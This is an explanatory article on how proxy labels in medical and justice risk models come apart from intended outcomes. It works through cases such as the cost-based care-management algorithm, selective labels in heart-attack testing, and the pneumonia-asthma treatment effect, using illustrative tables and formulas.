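# Proxy training objectives and how deployers of high-stakes AI systems misread them

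## What is a proxy training objective, and what does it mean to misread one?

A predictive model is a formula that a computer fits to records of past cases and then applies to new ones. Hospitals use these models to choose patients for extra care, courts to inform bail decisions, and child-protection agencies to sort hotline calls. The output is usually a number called a risk score.

The people who act on these scores care about things that are hard to look up, such as whether a patient is getting sicker or a child is in danger. So the *developer*, the organisation that builds the model, trains it to predict something a database does hold, such as a hospital admission or a second call about the same child. This recorded stand-in is a *proxy target*, and a model has a *proxy training objective* when its training minimises error on a proxy target. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses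 the model, *misreads* that objective if it treats the score as a measure of the sickness or danger itself.

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, call the same gap reward misspecification, meaning that training maximises a quantity that leaves out or distorts part of the designers' purpose. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people make it a target.

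### How training works

Training starts with a table of past cases. Each row holds what was on file about a person at one time (age, diagnoses, blood results) and a *label*, the value the model has to reproduce. In the simplest setup, the label is 1 if some event followed and 0 otherwise.

The computer gives every row a score between 0 and 1, compares each score with its label and adds up the errors. One common measure of error is the squared difference. With this measure, a score of 0.3 adds 0.49 to the total when the label is 1 and 0.09 when the label is 0. The computer then repeatedly adjusts the formula to reduce this total, called the *training objective*, until it stops falling.

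Suppose ten patients look identical on file and three of them have the label 1. If all ten get the score *s*, the average squared error is 0.3(1 − *s*)² + 0.7*s*². This is smallest at *s* = 0.3, where it equals 0.21, compared with 0.25 at *s* = 0.1 or 0.5. The best score always equals the share of patients labeled 1, so a well-trained model's output approximates the fraction of similar past cases that carried that label. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, write this as E[*Y* | *X*], the expected recorded outcome *Y* given the recorded facts *X*, where *Y* is whatever the developer put in the label column.

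Developers also choose how to measure error, and that choice can cause problems on its own. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they pick targets. One had led work on a tool that marked school essays on a six-point scale. The team adopted the most prominent measure of agreement in the research literature, and the resulting model almost never gave a six. Some students rewrote an essay dozens of times trying to get one. The team then switched to a different measure.

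### One score, from illness to phone call

In a hypothetical hospital, nurses can follow up 100 patients by telephone. Staff want to reach the people who will become seriously ill in the coming year, early enough to help. Serious illness is the *intended outcome*. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) suggest defining this outcome before anyone opens a dataset, by asking what question the staff would put to an oracle who could answer anything about the future.

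The hospital's database doesn't contain the oracle's answer, but it does record emergency admissions, so the developer labels each past patient 1 if they had an emergency admission to this hospital within twelve months and 0 otherwise. Many of these labels will match the intended outcome, but many others won't. A woman who became gravely ill and went to a different hospital gets a 0. So does a man whose doctor treated him early enough to prevent an emergency admission, an example of what researchers call decision dependency. Someone with a mild infection and nobody at home to look after them may get a 1.

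The model scores a new patient at 0.60. That score supports only the claim that about 60 in 100 past patients with similar records had an emergency admission here within a year.

The last step is the decision. The nurses call everyone who scores 0.5 or more, a cut-off that did not come from the training. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that a threshold can reflect a budget, or a view about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss the threshold for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend advanced surgery from a probability of 10% upwards, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for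 each one on a malignant tumour. When clinicians from several countries discussed the matter, their acceptable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, so two hospitals could reasonably make different decisions about surgery for the same woman with the same score.

### Why developers use proxies at all

Often the intended outcome is not recorded. Nobody observes all crime, so developers of bail tools have instead used re-arrest, or re-arrest that led to a conviction. Sometimes the outcome takes too long to observe. A developer who cares about heart disease over the next decade must wait ten years for new labels or use an outcome that can be measured sooner.

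Sometimes people disagree about what the outcome is. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) contrasts spam, which most people can agree on, with an employer who wants to predict who will be a "good" employee and chooses rarely being late as the label. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, they may be late more often, so the label counts against them even when they do the job better than their colleagues.

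Convenience also affects the choice of proxy. In the best-known case, an algorithm predicted medical spending as a stand-in for sickness. Liu and colleagues think this choice follows naturally from how institutions produce data, since hospitals collect much of theirs to bill insurers. Ease of prediction matters too. One data scientist in the study by Guerdan and colleagues wanted to predict complications of diabetes, but found heart problems hard to predict from the available biomarkers and switched to kidney function. The project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the data scientist would have been stricter about a model for clinical use.

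Language-model agents can also influence which outcome measure people choose. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study of expert analysts working with such agents, in which 92% of the analysts picked the measure their agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

### A poor proxy and a misreading are different faults

A proxy is poor for a given use when it tracks the intended outcome badly, or tracks it better for some people than for others. The developer is responsible for this fault, which arises when the label is chosen. A misreading is a false belief about what the score measures, held by a deployer or by a *user* such as a nurse or judge.

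They often occur together. The invented hospital's developer trains the model to predict admissions because the records don't include illness, the brochure calls the product a health risk score, and the ward staff believe the brochure. Ordinary professional language makes this confusion easy. Guerdan and colleagues cite an example from the scholar Mussgnug. People who estimate poverty from satellite images tend to describe their work as "predicting poverty", when they are predicting one particular measurement of it.

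But either fault can occur alone. Suppose the hospital's bed manager uses the admission score to plan winter staffing. Admissions are exactly what the manager cares about, so the model has no proxy problem for this purpose. If an outpatient clinic then uses the same scores to cancel check-ups for everyone at 0.05, because it assumes they are healthy, some sick people will lose their check-ups even though the model is as sound as before.

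A real project came close to this. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes an algorithm that forecast how long patients would stay in hospital, so that case managers could focus on those with short forecasts and free up beds faster. Patients from less affluent postcodes tended to get longer forecasts, so they would have received less help from case managers if the project had not ended before deployment. The forecasts may well have been accurate. The problem was treating a long predicted stay as a sign that a case manager could do little for the patient.

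The opposite case is a weak proxy used carefully. Another interviewee in *Measurement as Bricolage* worked on an online mathematics tutor and wanted to know whether rewritten lessons helped poor readers. Proper reading scores existed for only a small fraction of schools, so the team used pupils' performance on an early lesson as a substitute. They checked it against the test scores they did have and used it only to judge the new content. Everyone who relied on it knew it was a substitute. The data scientist called the proxy imperfect and the application low-stakes, and said that something like university admissions might call for a stricter standard.

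Coston and colleagues call an algorithm valid when "it predicts the quantity that we think it does". An invalid algorithm can therefore be made valid in two ways. A developer can retrain the model on a better label, or a deployer can correct its idea of what the score means and claim less for it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) recommends the second remedy, advising reviewers of health research to keep the work but restrict its claim when the data support only a narrower one. Telling the nurses that their score predicts admissions would correct the misreading, but they would still have no good way to find the patients who are about to fall ill.

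### Three statistics that can all look good

Testing may not catch a poor proxy, because developers usually test a model by holding back some past cases and comparing its scores with the labels, which record the proxy itself. Developers still take the results seriously. Guerdan and colleagues found that their interviewees were flexible about validity, which takes judgement and several kinds of evidence to assess, but much more rigid about predictive performance. One interviewee decided whether a project should go ahead using a cut-off of 0.7 on AUROC, a measure of predictive performance.

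The table below gives invented results for 1,000 patients at the invented hospital. Its last column holds the oracle's answers.

| Score | Patients | Emergency admission within a year (label) | Serious illness within a year (intended outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 30 | 75 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The predictions here are perfectly calibrated against the label, since the observed frequencies match the predicted 5% (30 of 600), 20% (60 of 300), and 60% (60 of 100).

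*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome. The nurses' threshold of 0.5 flags 100 patients, and 60 of them have an emergency admission, so the value is 60%. Calling 100 patients at random would have found about 15 with an emergency admission.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The table has 150 × 850 = 127,500 pairs of one case with the outcome and one without. Counting ties as half, the model's AUROC is 0.78, which is above the 0.7 bar.

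Now run the same sums on the last column. Among patients with a score of 0.60, only 30% become seriously ill, so the positive predictive value halves. Among those with a score of 0.05 the rate is 12.5%, two and a half times the prediction. AUROC drops to 0.58, not far above guessing. Half of all the patients who become seriously ill, 75 of 150, are in the lowest band and will never get a call. (A quick check of the averages would miss all this, because the scores add up to 150 expected cases and there are 150 seriously ill patients.)

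No real hospital has that last column, which is why the developer used a proxy. The hospital can compute statistics only from the label, and these measure how well the model reproduces it. A better-fitting model might raise 0.78 to 0.85 and leave 0.58 unchanged. Coston and colleagues make the same point about bail tools, where a model that looks accurate on re-arrest may be quite inaccurate on crime. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) observes that it is also unclear how high a score on a proxy ought to be. A model that scores high enough to pass may turn out to predict something that nobody should be using, such as race or gender.

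These statistics are incomplete even when the target is right. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, yet even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Calibration would expose this error. They also argue that no AUROC value makes a model useful, and that good discrimination and calibration together do not show that a model should guide decisions, because neither accounts for the consequences of mistakes.

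A proxy can differ from the real outcome systematically, and records from more patients won't average out that kind of error. Researchers often assume the difference is only noise, according to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, but existing work points to systematic differences in a variety of settings, including between offending and arrest. If the invented hospital's missing patients are mostly people who live far away, another five years of records will leave out the same people. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that racial bias is harder to detect when it enters through a mismeasured proxy than other kinds of algorithmic bias are.

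Finding the flaw can require asking where the labels came from. One health-care data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed was building a model to flag patients in a general clinic who were at risk of coeliac disease. The model predicted test results with good accuracy. Then the data scientist realised that the patients with test results had already looked sick to a doctor, whereas the clinic would run the model on everyone who came in. The team considered several workarounds, found none feasible, and dropped the project.

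## How does a recorded label come apart from what it stands for?

A heart attack is recorded as a 1 in a label column only if the patient reaches a hospital, a doctor suspects a heart problem and orders a test, the test detects the problem, and someone enters a code, often so that the hospital can bill for the visit. If any step fails, the label is 0, and nothing in the training table distinguishes it from the 0 of a healthy person.

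Modest differences at each step multiply. Suppose 10% of people in each of two towns have a disease, and the test for it is always accurate. In the well-served town, 90% of the sick see a doctor, doctors test 80% of those, and 95% of the results reach the database, so the database shows a disease rate of 6.8%. In the poorly served town, 70% of the sick see a doctor, doctors test 60% of those, and 95% of the results again reach the database, which shows a rate of 4.0%. A model trained on both sets of records will score people from the poorly served town as much healthier than they are.

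Filtering continues after patients reach the hospital. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) compared matched groups of emergency patients from 2011 to 2019, adjusting for vital signs and diagnoses. Staff were more likely to classify men as urgent, and to admit them, than comparable women. Some of that difference may reflect signs of illness missing from the records. But staff decide whom to admit, so a model trained on admissions learns their habits as well as how ill patients are.

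### Need multiplied by access

Roughly, the label equals need multiplied by access, where access is the share of a person's need that turns into recorded care.

| | Need | Access | Cost (the label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 7 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Patient B | 9 | 0.7 | 6.3 |

Patient B is sicker, but a model that predicts both patients' costs perfectly will rank patient A higher. More training won't change the order, because the model already has zero error on the label.

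Differences in access distort the ranking when they correlate with something in the records, such as an address or last year's spending, because the model can then learn to predict access as well as need. Purely random differences would mostly average out. If everyone had the same low access, say 0.7, all the labels would shrink in proportion and the ranking would stay the same.

The formula also gives a test for *label choice bias*, which is error that arises because the proxy target relates differently to the intended outcome in different groups. If two patients both have a predicted cost of 7, the one with full access has a need of 7, and the one with an access of 0.7 has a need of 10. So members of a group with poorer access should be sicker than other people with the same score. Detecting this pattern requires a measure of sickness other than the label.

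### The algorithm that predicted spending

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to identify the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, organisations apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

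Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital. Researchers usually study such products from the outside, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the training objective and the patients' later health records.

The main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the current year. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme. For those above the 55th, it sent the patient's doctor background information and asked whether the programme might help.

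The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A hospital that checked calibration against the label, even separately by race, would have found little wrong.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Drawing on earlier research, the team calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

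Differences in access to care explain how both sets of results can be true. Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. This gap doesn't appear in simple averages, where Black patients cost 12% more than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), because they also had 58% more active chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20).

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several others, including difficulty with transport, conflicts with work or childcare, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

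### Changing the label

The study's best-known result is that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly swapped a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The swaps use each patient's actual conditions in the forecast year, which no model has in advance. So 46.5% measures how large the disparity was, and a hospital that switched to a better label should expect a smaller change.

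In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of total costs found in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
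|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the training label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients. But the two models identify almost the same share of avoidable costs, so a buyer who compared them on that outcome alone would have no reason to prefer either.

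The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the model's design. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. When the paper came out, the new label was still experimental, and they hoped to use it in a later version of the product.

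Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score would have made it 26.9%.

### Was spending a reasonable target?

Obermeyer and colleagues think cost was a reasonable choice of label, at least at first sight. The programme exists partly to save money, and the patients who will cost the most may be the ones who benefit most. Insurance claims record spending well, whereas health has no single precise measure. The rest of the industry also chose cost. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. For an insurer setting next year's budget, spending is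 the quantity of interest rather than a proxy for it.

The way care-management programmes work weakens this defence. According to the evidence the paper reviews, they prevent sudden deteriorations that would put people in hospital, but they increase spending on things like primary care and help at home, and they don't reduce costs overall. A manager who wants savings should therefore care about *avoidable* costs. Training on those would have raised the proportion of Black patients in the top group from 14.1% to 21.0% while still aiming to save money.

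The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label because it includes only conditions a doctor has diagnosed. Poor access to care can therefore reduce recorded illness as well as spending. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the 26.3% gap is an underestimate, and a model trained on diagnoses will keep some of the bias. The new label is still better because it depends less on access, and the laboratory results are some evidence that the improvement is real.

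In lecture slides about the study, Mullainathan (2021), who co-wrote it, says the label was the immediate cause of the inequity, because the algorithm optimised the objective it was given. He then asks why anyone chose costs rather than health as the label. A new statistical technique for removing bias would not have answered that question, and the fix the team tried didn't need one.

### When the label is an expert's opinion

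Instead of using a by-product of care such as spending, developers can ask experts for labels. Many medical imaging models, such as those that look for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, learn from doctors' readings. In slides on this practice, Obermeyer (2023) warns that an algorithm trained this way learns to automate human judgement, so it will replicate the problems in that judgement and even scale them up.

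A study of knee pain shows what the experts' labels can leave out. Black patients with knee osteoarthritis tend to report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same severity grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade may miss something inside it. Doctors developed the standard grading scale decades ago in white British populations.

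A team that included Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on about 25,000 knee X-rays, using the patient's own pain score for each knee as the main label, and tested it on patients it had not seen. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the model's score accounted for 43%, according to slides published by the National Academies. The improvement was smaller but still large for gaps by income and education.

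The model worked only from the image, so much of the unexplained pain must correspond to something in it. The model's scores also predicted pain better than the grades did among Black patients alone and among other patients alone, so it had not simply learned to recognise race from the X-ray. When the team removed all Black patients from the training data, the model explained much less of the racial gap, though still more than the grades did.

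The choice of label could affect who gets an operation. If doctors judged severity by the model's score instead of the standard grade, the proportion of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement would double, from 11% to 22%. This estimate comes from past data, and the study did not test whether these patients would do better with surgery. Neither measure predicts one person's pain well, since the model explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients and the grade explained 10%.

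Hospital image archives contain radiologists' readings, but X-rays paired with patients' reports of pain are much harder to find. Like medical spending, the readings were a convenient label.

### When most people have no label

Every patient in the spending study had a label, even if poor access to care had distorted it. In other datasets, an earlier decision determines whether a case gets a label at all, a problem called *selective labels*. This problem ended the coeliac disease project, where only patients who had already looked sick to a doctor had test results. Courts also have this problem, because they find out whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if a judge releases that person first.

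Imagine 1,000 emergency patients, 80 of whom (8%) have a blocked artery. Doctors test 200 patients and find 40 of the blockages, and the other 40 patients with blockages go home untested. A model trained only on the tested patients learns from data with a 20% blockage rate. A model trained on all 1,000, with untested patients labeled as having no blockage, learns from data with a 4% rate. Either model can look well calibrated on held-back records, because those records have the same gaps.

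Statistical corrections can help if doctors decided whom to test using information in the patients' records, because the developer can then compare tested patients with untested ones whose records look the same. If doctors relied on something not in the records, such as how grey a patient looked, patients with matching records may differ in how ill they were.

In Obermeyer's work on heart attacks, 98–99% of patients had no result from the relevant test. His team trained a model to predict blockages in the coronary arteries using the patients who had been tested. To check the model on everyone else, the researchers looked for indirect evidence of heart attacks that doctors had missed, and for places where the decision to test was close to random.

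*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) compares hospital shifts that test patients for heart attack at different rates. Patients don't usually choose which shift they arrive on, so the comparison can show what testing does for similar people. The study found that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Financial incentives can't easily explain both errors. The evidence suggests that doctors use too simple a model of risk and put too much weight on typical symptoms such as chest pain. If so, an AI model trained on tested patients has the fewest examples of the heart attacks that doctors are worst at spotting.

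Labels can also be missing more often for some races than for others. In *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) studied patients in Florida and inferred in hindsight which of them had strokes that doctors initially missed. Doctors missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less. A developer who used the original diagnosis as the label would train a model on data that wrongly marks many of these patients as not having had a stroke.

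### When more information makes the model worse

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) point out in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data measure a model's inputs imperfectly, as well as its labels. They warn that models trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

Some people go to the doctor about every ailment. They collect long lists of minor diagnoses, and if they have a small stroke, they are also more likely to see a doctor who can record it. A diagnosis with no bearing on the brain, such as a sinus infection, could therefore help a model predict *recorded* strokes, because it indicates that the person goes to the doctor.

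*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that extra inputs can do harm when the label is a proxy, although developers usually assume such inputs are harmless because a model can ignore the useless ones. An input that carries information about access will improve predictions of the label, and for that reason it can make predictions of need worse.

Suppose a group of patients have identical diagnoses and a need of 8 each. Half live near the hospital, with an access of 1.0, and cost 8 each. The other half live far away, with an access of 0.6, and cost 4.8 each. A model that uses only diagnoses predicts the average cost, 6.4, for everyone. If the developer adds addresses, the model can predict both costs exactly.

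| Inputs | Average squared error on cost | Average squared error on need |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Diagnoses and addresses | 0 | 5.12 |

The addresses have made the model perfect by the only measure available to the developer, but its error on need has doubled. The ranking is also worse, because these patients are equally sick and the model now puts those who live nearby first.

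The paper proves a general version of this. Let *G* be the amount by which an added input reduces the average squared error on the label. Let *C* be the average covariance between the larger model's predictions and the intended outcome, among cases that look identical without the new input. (Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.) Adding the input then changes the average squared error on the intended outcome by

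*G* − 2*C*.

In the example, *G* is 2.56. Need doesn't vary within the group, so *C* is 0 and the error rises by 2.56. An extra input reduces the error on the intended outcome only if *C* is more than half of *G*. Developers ordinarily have in mind the case where the label is the intended outcome, so *C* equals *G* and the input can only help. *C* also equals *G* when the label differs from the intended outcome only by independent random noise.

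*C* can even be negative. In the paper's main example, two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. If living there has little effect on how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer offences. Yet police are more likely to arrest that person again, so adding neighbourhood as a predictor moves the prediction of future offending in the wrong direction.

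Another test of the idea used a synthetic version of the care-management study's data, which the study's researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. It compared two models trained to predict future costs. One had 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The measure was how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size tested, and it enrolled more Black patients.

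This doesn't give developers a simple rule for choosing inputs, because calculating *C* requires data on the intended outcome, and a developer with enough of that data would train on it directly. The paper suggests collecting the true outcome for a small sample, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to compare two sets of inputs. If that is impossible, developers can simulate the outcome under a range of assumptions and see whether the choice of inputs changes. Both approaches require someone to think about how the label came to be recorded, which people often expect a large dataset to make unnecessary.

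### Sorting the cases

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) brings these problems into one framework. It diagrams how training data is produced, with arrows from the recorded facts, and from information only the human decision-maker could see, to the decision, the intended outcome and the label. The paper derives five sources of bias from this diagram.

| Source of bias | What goes wrong | Example |
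|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the intended outcome | Spending used for sickness; radiologists' grades used for the severity of knee disease |
| Selective labels | The label exists only after certain decisions | Test results for heart attacks |
| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some kinds of people | Fewer stroke tests for Black patients |
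| Confounding | Something missing from the file affected both the decision and the outcome | A doctor orders a test because the patient looks grey |
| Intervention effects | The decision changed the outcome | Early treatment prevents an emergency admission |

Measurement error can affect any label. In the framework, the other four problems arise only in tasks with *decision dependency*, where the decision a model informs also affects the recorded outcomes. Grading an X-ray does not change the knee, so measurement error was the only one of the five that applied to the knee study. Enrolling someone in a care programme can improve their health and raise their costs, so Obermeyer and colleagues also had to consider intervention effects in the spending study. They ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on the health measures they used.

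Some cases fit more than one row. A stroke that nobody tested for is a selective-label problem if the developer leaves the patient out, and measurement error if the developer enters a 0. The distinctions still matter for choosing a remedy. A new label removed most of the disparity in the spending algorithm because the hospital already had better information about everyone's health. But changing the label can't supply test results for patients nobody tested.

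Guerdan and colleagues also separate two steps that developers tend to treat as one. Measurement is choosing a recorded stand-in for the intended outcome, and prediction is training a model on that stand-in. Testing on held-back records checks only the prediction step, so the measurement step needs other evidence, including audits for label choice bias.

Researchers who study how people work with these models have mostly skipped the measurement step too. In 66 of the 72 experiments on human decision-making with predictive models covered by one review, they assumed that the label was the same as the intended outcome, that people had no information beyond the model's inputs, and that decisions had no effect on outcomes. In an experiment designed that way, with cost as the label, a nurse who put patient B ahead of patient A would be counted as making a mistake.

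## Why can an accurate risk score be a bad guide to treatment?

A model that predicts deaths accurately can still mislead a doctor who is deciding whom to treat, because some patients in the hospital's records survived but would have died without treatment. This can happen even though death is one of the most reliable labels in those records and is exactly what doctors want to prevent.

A model trained on recorded outcomes learns the effects of past treatment along with the effects of illness, which is another case of *decision dependency*. Its score forecasts what will happen if doctors keep treating patients as before, so it can be wrong when a doctor uses it to change treatment.

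### Risk with and without treatment

For a given patient and treatment, let *Y*(1) be the outcome with the treatment and *Y*(0) the outcome without it, where 1 means death and 0 means survival. Only one of the two happens, so the records hold *Y*(1) for the patients who got the treatment and *Y*(0) for everyone else.

A model trained on a mixture of treated and untreated patients estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the death rate among similar patients under whatever treatment they got. A doctor deciding who needs the treatment often wants E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the death rate if none of them got it.

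Here is an invented example with two groups of pneumonia patients.

| | Death rate on a ward | Death rate in intensive care | Share sent to intensive care | Death rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 15% | 5% | 90% | 6% |
| Patients without asthma | 10% | not known | 0% | 10% |

The 6% is the average of the two death rates for asthma patients, weighted by how many went to each place (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15%). A well-trained model will give asthma patients a score of 0.06 and the others 0.10, so it will rank the group in more danger as safer. If the hospital took the scores as a measure of danger and kept all its asthma patients on the ward, deaths among every 1,000 of them would rise from 60 to 150. Tests on held-back records would not reveal the problem, because asthma patients in those records also died at a rate of 6%.

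More generally, if a share *p* of similar patients got the treatment, the records show

E[*Y* | *X*] = *p* E[*Y*(1) | *X*] + (1 − *p*) E[*Y*(0) | *X*].

When *p* is close to 0, the recorded death rate is close to the untreated one. If only 2% of the asthma patients had gone to intensive care, the recorded death rate would be 14.8%, and the model would rank the groups correctly. When *p* is close to 1, the records contain very little information about what happens without treatment.

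Like the corrections for selective labels, the formula assumes that doctors relied only on what is in the records, which is often false. The few asthma patients who stay on the ward are probably the mildest cases, and their death rate might be 7%. In that case the 15% wouldn't appear anywhere in the hospital's data. Most statistical methods for estimating outcomes without treatment need the same assumption.

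### The pneumonia model

The invented example simplifies a real case. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They planned to test whether such predictions could help doctors admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for those patients, safer.

The most accurate model was a neural network, whose formula is too complex for a person to read. On one dataset, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. Another less accurate model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

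The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in a talk summary, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that they still thought the pattern was probably real and offered two explanations. Hospitals probably admitted most pneumonia patients with asthma immediately, some straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

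If a hospital used the score to send asthma patients home, they would lose the protection of intensive care but keep the benefit of having arrived early, so part of their lower risk might remain. The hospital can't separate the two effects using only a list of who died.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the model without asthma patients. But they had found the problem only because a different model was readable, and they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also got unusually intensive care, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

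In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. Of its 14,199 patients, 1,542 (10.9%) died. They used a newer model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, so that a person can inspect every part. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.843). The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these patterns too.

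So the earlier team had been right to worry about patterns it couldn't see. But readable models only partly solve the problem. The researchers noticed the asthma rule because it was so surprising. If good treatment had merely halved the apparent danger of some other condition, the curve would still have pointed in the expected direction, and probably nobody would have questioned it. And someone who corrects the asthma weight by hand has to choose a new value that can't be worked out from the data.

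Caruana also points out that the uncorrected model is right for some purposes. An insurer that wants to know how many pneumonia patients will survive, and how much money to set aside for their care, should use a model that gives asthma patients a low risk, because their risk is low given the care they get.

### Why better labels don't solve this

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this mismatch *target specification bias*. It arises when the labels measure something different from what decision-makers have in mind, and Tal argues that it can persist even when every label is correct. There is no reason to think that the pneumonia project miscounted deaths, but the doctors wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same care, and no hospital treats all its patients alike.

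This makes the problem harder to fix than the one in the spending algorithm, where the developer could change the label from costs to chronic conditions. The pneumonia data had no better label, because the label was already the outcome of interest, death. More data from the same hospital wouldn't have helped either, because its doctors would have kept sending asthma patients to intensive care.

Diagnoses can have the same problem. Many models for detecting skin cancer learn from biopsy results, which are highly reliable. But Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so early cancers in this group may be scarce in the data. Doctors want to know what a timely test would find in their patient, and they can't learn that from accurate records of late tests.

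A doctor who takes the score of 0.06 to be an asthma patient's risk on an ordinary ward has misread it, whichever definition of "accurate" one prefers. One could object that a model is accurate if it predicts the real world, since nobody designed these models to predict a hypothetical one. Tal replies that labels are only a stand-in for what users want to know, so matching them can't be the final test of accuracy. This disagreement is partly about what the word "accurate" means.

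Tal proposes a remedy from the science of measurement. Physicists define the second by the radiation of an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has, so they estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal and include the uncertainty in its stated accuracy. Tal would like developers to report a model's accuracy similarly, relative to the hypothetical outcome and with a margin of error, but says that methods for doing this in machine learning are still at an early stage.

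Someone also has to decide which hypothetical outcome the score should predict. "The same care for everyone" could mean a ward bed for everyone or an intensive care bed for everyone, and a doctor comparing two treatments may need a prediction for each. Patients, doctors and insurers may want different things from the same score. Tal concludes that choosing the target takes medical knowledge and consultation as well as statistics.

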